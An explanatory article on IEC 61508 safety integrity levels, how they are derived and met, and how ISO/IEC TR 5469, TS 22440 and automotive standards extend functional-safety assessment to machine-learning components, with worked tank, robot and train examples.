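# Safety integrity levels (IEC 61508) as a model for AI risk tiering

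## What a safety integrity level is

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, for how reliably a protective function in a machine, plant or vehicle must work. The grades come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic standard for electronic and computer-based safety systems, and engineers apply them to systems as different as refinery shutdowns and railway signals. Governments and AI developers now sort AI systems into tiers, each with its own safeguards. SILs are an obvious model for these tiers because they match the effort put into safety to the size of the risk. How well the model suits AI depends on what a SIL measures, which is narrower than the name suggests.

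Until the 1980s, the safety systems of industrial plants ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that these devices belonged in a safety system at all, according to *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026). Engineers could follow what a relay circuit did, but a software fault might stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. Programs were also easier to alter than wiring, and each change could add new faults. But programmable systems could diagnose their own faults and handle plants too complex for hardwired logic.

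IEC 61508 set conditions for industry's use of programmable electronics in safety-related systems. IEC published the first edition in parts between 1998 and 2000. The second, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), is still current; the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date of a third, which will address AI. The standard is deliberately generic, and committees have based sector standards on it, including IEC 61511 for the process industry and ISO 26262 for cars. It starts from the premise that with complex electronics nobody can, in practice, determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour, as IEC (2004) acknowledged in a short guide to the first edition.

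### From a hazard to a level

An analysis begins with the *equipment under control*, the machine, plant or vehicle whose hazards need to be controlled. It may be a single tank, a ship's propulsion system or a stretch of railway track. Engineers initially exclude the safety devices because they need to know how dangerous the equipment would be without them.

A *safety function* is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The safety function is roughly that when the cover rises 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and a brake stops the blade within one second. The requirement also specifies how certain this must be to happen, which in the example is SIL 2.

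A *dangerous failure* is one that stops the safety function from working when someone needs it, such as the switch on the cover sticking so that the blade keeps spinning under the operator's hand. A failure that stops the blade while the cover is shut is not dangerous, because it only interrupts production.

A team determines the SIL in a fixed order. It first lists the hazardous events, often in a workshop where participants pair quantities such as flow or pressure with prompts such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and ask what each deviation could lead to. For each event, the team estimates how often it would happen and how severe the harm could be with no protection beyond the equipment's ordinary controls. It then compares this risk with the *tolerable risk*, which IEC defines as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The gap between the two is the risk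 reduction still needed. Other measures, such as a mechanical relief valve or a wall around a tank, can provide some of that reduction. The electronic safety function must provide the rest, and the amount it must provide determines the SIL.

The tolerable figure comes from outside the calculation, and IEC 61508 does not set it. Lundteigen cites the offshore oil and gas industry, which often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the supporting structure, no more than once in 10,000 years, and typically sets a limit ten times stricter for each single event that could cause the loss. Lundteigen acknowledges that setting such a number is uncomfortable, since it implies that some deaths are acceptable if they are rare enough. The standard also does not assign a SIL to any particular function or prescribe one method of determining it; Part 5 gives both quantitative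 and qualitative examples.

### The two failure measures

Each SIL corresponds to a range of permitted failure, which IEC expresses in two ways, depending on how often the function has to act. Lundteigen reproduces the limits below from the standard. The risk reduction factor beside them is calculated here as the reciprocal of the PFD.

| SIL | PFD: average probability of dangerous failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH: average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
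|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The PFD column applies to functions that have to act less than once a year on average. A typical example is an overfill trip on a tank, which sits idle for years and may turn out not to work when the level rises too far. The PFH column applies to functions that have to act more often, as with a machine guard that an operator opens many times a shift, and to functions that run continuously as part of normal operation. A failure in these functions has little time to go unnoticed before it matters, so the useful measure is how often failures occur.

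The two columns use very different numbers, but they agree at one demand a year. A function with a PFD of 0.001 that faces one demand a year will let through about 0.001 hazardous events a year. A year has a little under 10,000 hours, so that is roughly 10⁻⁷ an hour. Both the PFD and the hourly rate are on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

IEC also prohibits setting a failure target below 0.00001 per demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a single safety system, because the committee judged that relatively complex systems could do no better at the time. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out even SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, while railway signalling relies on it because it lacks other layers of protection. A function that needs less than SIL 1 generally falls outside the standard.

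### A worked example

Suppose that a storage tank would overfill once in 10 years if nothing but its ordinary level control stood in the way, and that the operator can tolerate an overfill 0.0002 times a year, which is once in 5,000 years. The safety function is to close the inlet valve when the level gets too high. For functions in low demand, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* *Determined?* gives the rule that the required PFD is the tolerable rate of the hazardous event divided by the rate of demands:

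PFD ≤ 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002

The function may therefore fail at most twice in 1,000 calls. The risk reduction factor is 1 / 0.002 = 500, which is SIL 2 in the table.

Small changes around the tank can change the required SIL, even when the liquid and the damage a spill would do stay the same. If worse level control brought the tank close to overfilling once a year, the permitted PFD would drop to 0.0002 and the same valve closure would need SIL 3. If instead the operator added an independent mechanical shut-off that works nine times out of ten, the electronic function would need a PFD of only 0.02, which is SIL 1.

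A SIL grades the risk reduction required of a safety function, not the severity of the hazard. Lundteigen gives the example of a tank that may burst from overpressure and explode, which is among the most serious events in the process industry. The existing layers of protection limit the frequency to once in 833 years, but the criterion is once in 10,000 years. Adding a function with a PFD of 0.05 reduces the frequency to once in 16,667 years. That function is only SIL 1, the lowest level, because the other layers already provide most of the risk reduction.

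A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a product or a company. The trade's terms can be misleading, because manufacturers sell pressure transmitters and controllers with "SIL certificates", and assessors certify the manuals that companies follow when developing software. A device's certificate supports its use in functions up to a certain SIL. The function includes everything from the sensor through the logic to the valve or brake, so a certified transmitter gives no protection if the valve is too weak to close against the flow. Where one system carries out several functions with different SILs, IEC 61508 requires the whole system to meet the demands of the highest, unless the functions are sufficiently independent of each other. This stops a fault in a minor function from disabling a major one, but each SIL still applies to a function rather than to the system.

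### Random hardware failures

Meeting a SIL takes two separate kinds of work because equipment fails in two ways. A *random hardware failure* comes from wear or chance, such as when a valve spring breaks or a circuit in a sensor burns out. No one can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across many similar parts is steady enough for engineers to estimate and use in calculations.

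The simplest version of the calculation covers a single device whose dangerous failures stay hidden until someone tests it. Let the device fail in this way at a rate λ, and let the operator test it at intervals of τ. A failure that strikes at a random moment between two tests lies undiscovered for half the interval on average, so the share of time during which the function is dead is about

PFD ≈ λτ / 2

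For the tank, with a PFD of 0.002 and one test a year, λ may be at most 0.004 a year, or one hidden dangerous failure per 250 years for the sensor, logic and valve together. Testing every six months would halve the PFD without making the equipment more reliable. Lundteigen makes this point about plants that shorten their test intervals to compensate for parts that prove worse than expected.

The PFD calculation depends on λ, and good values are hard to get. Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least 10 different applications before a manufacturer relies on field experience. With 1,000 devices in service, that takes 3.4 years, and a hardware or software upgrade can make the data worthless. The standard therefore also sets minimum redundancy rules that apply regardless of the calculated PFD. In Lundteigen's example, a SIL 2 function uses a pressure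 transmitter with embedded software, and 85% of the transmitter's failures are either safe or detected. Under the redundancy rules, the designer has to add a second transmitter.

### Systematic failures and software

A *systematic failure* is caused by a flaw in specification, design or operation, and recurs whenever the same conditions occur, until someone removes the flaw. Redundancy, the standard protection against random failures, can be useless against systematic ones.

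*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper from the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, opens with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and identical software reused from Ariane 4. About 39 seconds into the flight sequence, the software tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The reserve unit shut down, the active unit shut down for the same reason within a fraction of a second, and the rocket broke up. The hardware in both units had not failed; they shut down because their software made them.

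All software faults are systematic. Software does not wear out, so there is no physical process with a rate to measure, and Carrone concludes that no method restricted to random failures can yield the reliability of a system that contains software. Testing would also take impracticably long to establish high confidence. IEC acknowledges in the standard that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

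IEC instead grades the work. The higher the SIL, the stricter the techniques that developers must use to prevent flaws and catch those that get in. The tables that Lundteigen reproduces mark each technique at each level, with marks that include "mandatory", "highly recommended" and "recommended". Developers must give reasons for leaving out a highly recommended technique, and may replace a recommended one with an alternative of similar value. For hardware design, project management rules are mandatory at every level, but their required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Formal methods, which state a specification in mathematics, carry no recommendation at SIL 1 and are one of several recommended options from SIL 2 up. For software, IEC highly recommends a strongly typed programming language at every level, and adds systematic checks on the error-prone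 parts of the language at SIL 3 and 4. Suppliers turn these requirements into product rules. The manual for one ABB safety controller, for example, permits sequential function charts, a graphical way of programming, up to SIL 2 but not for SIL 3.

The second edition introduced the term *systematic capability*, a grade from SC 1 to SC 4 for how well an element of a safety system was developed to avoid systematic failures. The grade expresses confidence that the element is good enough in this respect for a function of the corresponding SIL, provided that the user follows the supplier's instructions. An SC 2 software module can therefore be used in the tank's SIL 2 trip. Its grade is a judgement about specifications, reviews, tools and tests, and is not based on a failure rate. An annex to Part 7 describes a probabilistic approach to software, but Part 7 is only informative, so developers can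 comply without using it.

The tank's trip therefore reaches SIL 2 on two kinds of evidence. Its engineers calculate from failure data that random faults in the sensor, logic hardware and valve give a PFD below 0.002. For the program, they show that they followed the techniques for SIL 2 rather than calculating a failure probability. IEC then allows them to claim that the function as a whole meets its numerical target. IEC says this rule is based on experience and judgement from industrial practice, but whether strict development achieves the failure rate in the table is disputed.

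## How AI standards extend IEC 61508

The software tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contain one entry on artificial intelligence, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", in the table on software architecture. IEC marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify the choice during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

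The entry covers AI that handles faults in a running safety system. It does not cover a neural network that performs the safety function itself, for instance by recognising a person in a robot's path. It also does not cover an AI tool that helps write the safety program, or an AI controller that runs the equipment while a conventional device guards against accidents.

ISO and IEC covered all of these uses in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). ISO and IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. As a technical report, TR 5469 is only informative and contains no requirements for developers to meet. Its scope is also narrower than its title suggests. Functional safety engineers prefer to design a hazard out, then to add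 guards and protective devices, and only then to warn the user. TR 5469 deals with AI in the protective devices and offers no method for designing hazards out or warning users.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC classify AI along two axes. The *usage level*, from A1 to D, depends on how directly the AI bears on a safety function. The *technology class* depends on how far known methods can assure the AI:

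- In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards.
- In class II, existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- In class III, existing standards are not enough and no known additional methods fill the gap.

"AI" here includes even a simple linear function whose parameters an engineer sets by hand. Such a function is class I because reviewers can check the engineer's knowledge as they would any other design decision. A function whose parameters are learned from data can also be class I if people can analyse and verify those parameters afterwards. Neural network parameters are often too complex for that, and ISO and IEC expect deep learning models to fall into class II or III.

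One component can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that execute a neural network are ordinary software that developers can review under IEC 61508, so they are class I even if the network is class III.

The table below crosses the two axes, following TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
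| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions automatically, as in diagnostics | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the system; the resulting function can decide automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
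| B2 | Helps only to develop the system; the resulting function cannot decide automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

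The class III column is the most important part of the table. For levels A1 to C, ISO and IEC write that "no appropriate set of properties with related methods and techniques is known" to reduce the risk sufficiently. Developers can use class III technology within existing standards only at level D, where the AI has no influence on safety.

The B levels cover more than they seem to. If engineers use an AI coding tool to write the program for a tank's overfill trip, the tool is at level B1, because the trip closes the valve automatically. Taken literally, the scheme would then give a class III tool no acceptable route, even though engineers could review the finished code line by line. A developer could reasonably argue that reviewing and testing the output is an additional method, which would move the tool to class II. ISO and IEC present the scheme as an example of a classification, so it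 leaves room for this argument.

Footnotes to the table allow learning during operation only at level D. At all other levels, the developer has to finish training before the system goes into use, because testing applies only to the model as it was when tested, and further learning changes the model. TR 5469 is less strict elsewhere, advising only that developers consider systems that keep learning "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.

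### From data to acceptance criteria

Where developers cannot directly show compliance with existing standards, ISO and IEC propose the *three-stage realization principle*. It divides building and running an AI system into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. For a neural network, the second stage includes training. The division is meant to draw attention to the data, not to serve as a new project life cycle. Data determines much of what an AI system does, and an ordinary software review would look mainly at the code.

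For each stage, developers define the properties they want, break these down into topics, choose detailed methods for each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. For a network that has to recognise people near a robot, one desirable property of the data is that the images represent the people and conditions the robot will meet. The topics might include posture, clothing and lighting, and one method would be to compare the images with the situations in the hazard analysis. The criterion could then be a minimum number of images for each of those situations. For the outputs, developers might require the network to estimate its own uncertainty and the robot to stop whenever the estimate exceeds a limit.

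The criteria then have to fit into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO and IEC tie this argument to rules that apply to any technology. One is ALARP, under which operators keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. Another is the French rule GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as an existing one.

The three stages give the evidence an order but do not ensure that it is sufficient. Developers choose the properties, methods and thresholds case by case. A thousand images of people crouching may be plenty or far too few, and the stages provide no way to determine which. The strength of the result depends on the overall argument, which leaves much of the responsibility to whoever assesses it.

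### Supervising an AI component

Engineers can also rely less on the AI by adding what TR 5469 calls a *supervisor*, a function that validates or approves the AI's decisions. A conventional supervisor can keep the system within safe limits. It may need to check only a speed, a distance or the level in a tank, and engineers can build it to a SIL with established methods. They do not have to explain how the AI reached its decision, because safety no longer depends on the decision being right.

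There is commercial demand for such combinations. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), most manufacturing robots follow fixed programs and cannot adjust to variations in material quality, which causes costly downtime. The institute has developed a safety architecture for Hitachi to let industrial robots use AI-based control safely.

The approach works only if someone can state the safe limits in advance and the equipment has a safe state to go to. For a tank, the limit is a maximum level and the safe state is a closed valve. A safe state is harder to define for a car on a motorway, because stopping suddenly may be more dangerous than driving on. ISO and IEC acknowledge that a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, for example when decisions are highly complex or a machine-learning system has learned new behaviours.

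A human can act as the supervisor instead, but ISO and IEC warn that this sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In their example, an autonomous car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver has not noticed the ice and takes over because they don't understand why the car is going slowly. To help human supervisors, ISO and IEC suggest a separate system, at level C or D, that simulates the likely outcomes of different decisions.

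### Three cases

Suppose a camera watches the area around a robot and a neural network decides when to cut the power. If nothing else stops the robot, the network is at level A1. The network is class II if the developer can show that extra testing, data checks and monitoring achieve the necessary risk reduction. Otherwise it is class III, and there is no known way to make it acceptable. The developer could add a conventional laser scanner that also stops the robot. If the scanner alone provided all the risk reduction needed, the network would drop to level C, which includes AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure is not critical.

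A network that only diagnoses sensor faults is at level A2. Conventional sensors and logic stop the robot, and the network looks for signs that a sensor has failed. ISO and IEC point out that the effect of the network's mistakes depends on how engineers use the diagnosis. When engineers calculate the failure probability, they may count on diagnostics to reveal hidden faults before the next test. If they count on the network for this and it misses faults, the real probability is higher than the calculated one. A mistake does less harm if the function meets its target without the network.

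An AI controller could replace the ordinary level control on the storage tank from the worked example, while the conventional trip still closes the inlet valve when the level gets too high. The AI is not part of the safety function, so it is at level C or D, depending on whether it can affect the trip. Separate hardware can stop the AI from corrupting the trip's program. But a poor controller would bring the tank close to overfilling more often, which would raise the demand rate on the trip, and ISO and IEC give a change in the demand rate as their example of level C. No sufficient methods are available for a class III controller at level C, even with a working trip behind it.

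Engineers can weaken this dependence by assuming the worst about the controller and designing the trip to an hourly failure rate, as they would for a function in constant use. Overfills then cannot happen more often than the trip fails, however often the AI controller causes a demand, provided that the operator repairs a failed trip before restarting. The tolerable frequency of 0.0002 overfills a year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which requires SIL 3. With the ordinary level control, which caused one demand in 10 years, the trip needed only SIL 2. The operator has to build the trip one level higher, but no longer needs to know how reliable the AI controller is. This is a strong argument for treating the controller as level D, although an assessor would have to agree that the separation is complete.

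### What the grid leaves to the SIL

The SIL 3 in the tank example came from the tolerable frequency of overfills, not from the grid of levels and classes, which doesn't include failure rates. A class II network at level A1 would occupy the same cell whether it was part of a SIL 1 function or a SIL 3 function, so engineers can't determine its probability of failure on demand from its classification.

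A technology is in Class III if nobody knows how to show that it is reliable enough, which can be a problem even if the requirement is modest. Class III is therefore not a fifth SIL above SIL 4, which requires a function to be extremely reliable.

The two scales are linked because class II requires methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, and the SIL determines how much is necessary. A given set of tests might therefore be enough to put a network in class II for a SIL 1 function but not for a SIL 3 function. The class can also change over time. ISO and IEC state that class III lacks methods "at the time of publication", so a new verification technique could move a technology from class III into class II even if the hazard stayed the same.

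### The third edition and TS 22440

IEC is bringing the three classes into IEC 61508 under the name "software technology classes". It circulated drafts of the third edition for a vote in February 2025, and the drafts of two parts differ on class III. The draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note, which allows the use of SILs for the *hardware* that runs such software. The draft of Part 3, which covers software, includes all three classes. The drafts also give different clause numbers for the class definitions, which suggests that the committee had not yet aligned them.

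The disagreement has little effect on what developers must do. In the foreword to the Part 3 draft, IEC limits the requirements on AI to references to outside guidance, so including class III would not add a method for assuring it. The disagreement matters more for whether developers may claim that class III software complies with IEC 61508. The Part 1 wording gives them no basis for that claim, while the Part 3 wording leaves it open to argument.

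Voting on the final drafts of both parts closed on 13 November 2026. In its summary of the new Part 1, IEC still lists a clarification on AI among the main changes. The corresponding list for Part 3 no longer includes AI, although IEC mentions guidance on "data driven systems". That guidance seems to concern software that users adapt through configuration data, not software that learns from data. Neither summary gives the final wording on class III.

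TS 22440, the three-part successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification, so it can set requirements. In *Artificial intelligence*, its entry for Part 1, the German standards body DIN describes requirements for AI within a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and for AI as a tool for developing safety functions. According to DIN, Part 2 gives guidance on the same matters and Part 3 gives examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the work applies to all types of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety.

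The specification may not be ready when the third edition starts to require it. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and DIN lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025. If the third edition comes out in early 2027 as expected and keeps the Part 1 wording, developers of class II software will need TS 22440 from the day the new edition applies to them.

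### The automotive standards

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, with grades from ASIL A to ASIL D in place of SILs, and deals with hazards that arise when electronics malfunction. But a camera system can miss a pedestrian in low sun without malfunctioning, because it cannot recognise people in that light. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such performance limitations, and TR 5469 refers readers to that standard's annex on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI in road vehicles. It covers the safety requirements for an AI component, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that the resulting evidence is good enough.

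## Why failure-rate targets fit machine learning poorly

IEC 61508 uses two kinds of evidence to show that a safety function meets its SIL, and neither suits a neural network. Failure rates describe hardware that wears out, which a trained network does not do. A strict development process suits programs that people write and review, but nobody writes a network's parameters. One proposal is to treat a network's error rate, which developers already measure routinely, like the failure rate of a sensor or a valve.

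### Charging errors to the random-failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) point out that hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the required SIL is the same whether the box contains relays, a program or a neural network. Only the assessment differs. A learned model gets its parameters from a finite sample of data and will sometimes be wrong, so they argue that its errors should count toward the allowed rate of random dangerous failures.

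Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number. The number follows a normal distribution in each group, and the classifier labels everything above a threshold z as "right". If the dangerous mistake is to label a left object "right", its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left group, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Engineers have to estimate m and σ from training examples. They therefore use pessimistic values from confidence limits, and for each of the two estimates they add γ, the chance that the true value is worse still. SIL 1 allows a PFD of up to 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm:

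0.05 = α + 2γ, for instance with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

The calculation works because they assume they know the shape of the distribution, which is why they call the example academic. With α at 0.025, the threshold is about two standard deviations above the left group's mean, and a moderate sample will contain some objects that far out. Splitting the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001 the same way gives an α of 0.000025, or one left object in 40,000. The threshold is then about four standard deviations out, where there are hardly any data and the answer depends almost entirely on the distribution being normal.

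It is also debatable whether these errors are random. A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains. Chance comes in through the inputs. Pai defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the network gets wrong

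The error rate therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings. If the robot moves to a darker hall, the input distribution P(x) changes, and so does the failure rate, even though the network is the same.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

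e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The same reasoning gives about 3 / PFD failure-free demands for a function that acts rarely. The table applies both rules to the most lenient value in each SIL's range.

| SIL | PFH limit | Failure-free hours | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units | Failure-free demands, for the PFD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days | 30 |
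| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months | 300 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years | 30,000 |

Braband and Schäbe also give 300 million hours for SIL 4, but 3 million for SIL 1, which corresponds to the strict end of the SIL 1 range. They add that it is hard to accumulate that many hours. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement from 3 / λ to about 4.7 / λ, even if the developers don't change the system.

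Developers usually repair software after it fails, but the repairs bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed failure data from the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Developers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the faults that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate extremely high dependability, such as 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, in systems that rely on complex software.

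By these figures, testing alone cannot demonstrate SIL 4 in continuous operation, or SIL 3 without a large fleet. It could still be enough for SIL 1, or for functions that act rarely. A neural network replacing the tank's overfill trip, which has a required PFD of 0.002, would need to handle about 1,500 demands without failure, and a test rig could produce those in weeks. If test length were the only difficulty, machine learning could meet the lower SILs.

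### Whether the test resembles real use

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that even a target of one failure in 1,000 demands is hard to test properly. Testers have to draw cases at random from the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use. The test rig has to reproduce the environment, and testers need a reliable way to judge whether each result is correct.

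For an overfill trip, the profile is little more than a liquid level rising at various speeds. For a camera that looks for people near a robot, it includes every combination of clothing, posture, lighting and clutter the factory will produce. Developers usually collect roughly equal amounts of training data for each category so that the model does well on all of them. As a result, the data do not reflect how often each case occurs. No such profile covers inputs chosen by an attacker.

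Statistical learning theory offers bounds on how far a model's error in use can exceed its error on the training data. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) applied one of these bounds to a deep-learning model of typical complexity. They would have needed around 10¹⁵ samples to keep the gap to about 0.00001. Tighter bounds exist for some cases, but Delseny and colleagues found no settled way to infer error in the field from error on a dataset.

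Rare cases make this worse. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A fleet of 1,000 units running for a year would have an 18% chance of exposing any given one of these faults. Those were ordinary programs, but a network that has to recognise people faces a similarly long list of unusual situations, and it may have a significant chance of meeting at least one of them even though each is improbable.

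The profile also changes over time. A factory may introduce new workwear or move a lamp, and the network then sees images unlike those in its training data. The usual remedy is retraining, which undermines the evidence already collected. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) point out in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that engineers cannot trace the effect of retraining to particular parts of a network's behaviour, so they have to revalidate the whole system each time. IEC 61508 lets developers rely on a long record of use, but only for exactly the same software and chip. A fleet of 1,000 units in constant use accumulates just under 9 million hours a year, so if the operator retrains the network annually, no version will reach the 30 million hours required for SIL 3.

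### From missed frames to failures per hour

Suppose a detector misses a person in one frame out of 1,000 and processes 10 frames a second, with someone always in view. It makes 36 errors an hour. If every error were a dangerous failure, the PFH would be 3.6 million times the SIL 1 limit. But a single missed frame doesn't make a robot hit someone, because the detector processes another frame a tenth of a second later.

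Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that misses a crouching person in one will probably miss them in the next. If errors were independent, the probability of missing a person for a full second, or 10 frames in a row, would be only 10⁻³⁰. The 36 errors could be isolated, harmless misses or one person missed for 3.6 seconds. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so converting it into a PFH requires knowing how the errors cluster.

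Pai works through a real design problem of this kind. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs, and a network has 12 images in which to find each sign before the system must alert the crew. The safety assessment allows the learned component a failure probability of 0.0002 per flight, already adjusted for an average of two signs. Suppose, as a simplification of Pai's design, that one detection in the 12 images is enough to trigger the alert. If errors are independent, the network can miss 49% of images and still meet the target, because 0.49¹² is about 0.0002. If errors are fully correlated, so that the network detects a sign in all 12 images or in none, it can miss only 0.02% of images, a limit nearly 2,500 times stricter.

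Redundant networks have the same weakness. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) examines cameras for driverless freight trains and takes 0.02 as the lowest misclassification probability that image recognition could then achieve. In one of its examples, a detection module has a 0.0016 probability of overlooking an obstacle. With two obstacles or periods of degraded data a day, that comes to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ hazards an hour, more than ten times the SIL 1 limit. The proposed design has three modules, with different training and different software, and brakes the train unless all three agree. If they err independently, the probability that all three overlook the same obstacle is 0.0016³, and the rate drops to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, which is better than SIL 4 requires. But if one miss in 100 is common to all three, perhaps because of fog, the rate is at least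 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is SIL 1 at best. Different training makes shared errors less likely, but a SIL 4 claim would require evidence that they are almost absent.

The hourly failure rate also depends on how often the system has to act. Delseny and colleagues consider a pedestrian detector that fails on one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. Both rates are far above the SIL 1 limit, and they differ only because obstacles are more frequent in the city.

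### What counts as a dangerous failure

A failure rate also requires a definition of failure. This is easy for a machine with a hinged cover over its blade, where a failure means the blade is still turning one second after the cover has risen 5 mm. No one can write an equally complete rule for which images show a person.

According to clause 9.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the choice of training data and the measure of error used in training replace a formal specification, so testers have no individual requirements to check one by one. Engineers usually design each protective measure in conventional software so that they can verify it alone, but the measures against different risks cannot be separated in a neural network. For example, adding images of crouching people to a training set may also change how the network handles people who are standing. Many established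 test techniques also work poorly or not at all, because the structure of a network does not correspond to the structure of the problem.

Standard accuracy figures also combine errors with very different consequences. Delseny and colleagues compare missing a pedestrian, which can be catastrophic, with braking hard for one who isn't there, which is serious but less so. The usual measures of error in training treat the two alike. Developers can weight them differently, but must first decide how much worse one is than the other.

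Part of this problem disappears at the level of the whole system. "The robot touches a person while moving at more than a set speed" is a clear dangerous event, whatever the network was supposed to recognise, and Braband and Schäbe's black box works well for setting a target for it. It is harder to work back from the event to a requirement on the network. Pai does this for one kind of sign, in a fixed number of images, at a known taxiing speed. When a task's goal is vaguer, there are fewer specifics to derive a requirement from. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, where a human driver fills in many details that no one has specified.

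### What ordinary software shares

Much of this also applies to conventional programs. The test-length calculation is the same for any black box, and Littlewood and Strigini were writing about conventional software in 1993. IEC 61508 relies on strict development instead of a measured failure rate, which has drawn criticism because a list of techniques does not produce a number. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate software at SIL 4, while Part 7 says that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Civil aviation guidelines avoid this contradiction. According to Pai, they set failure probabilities for hardware but deliberately set none for software, and grade only the rigour of its development.

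Bloomfield and Rushby explain how strict development can still support a claim about failure rates. With no other information, n hours without failure give only about even odds of another n. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. If a new system's units will run for a combined 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to start, and each year's experience supports the claim for the next. This makes the testing feasible, but the method still depends on conditions staying the same, and early users bear more risk than later ones.

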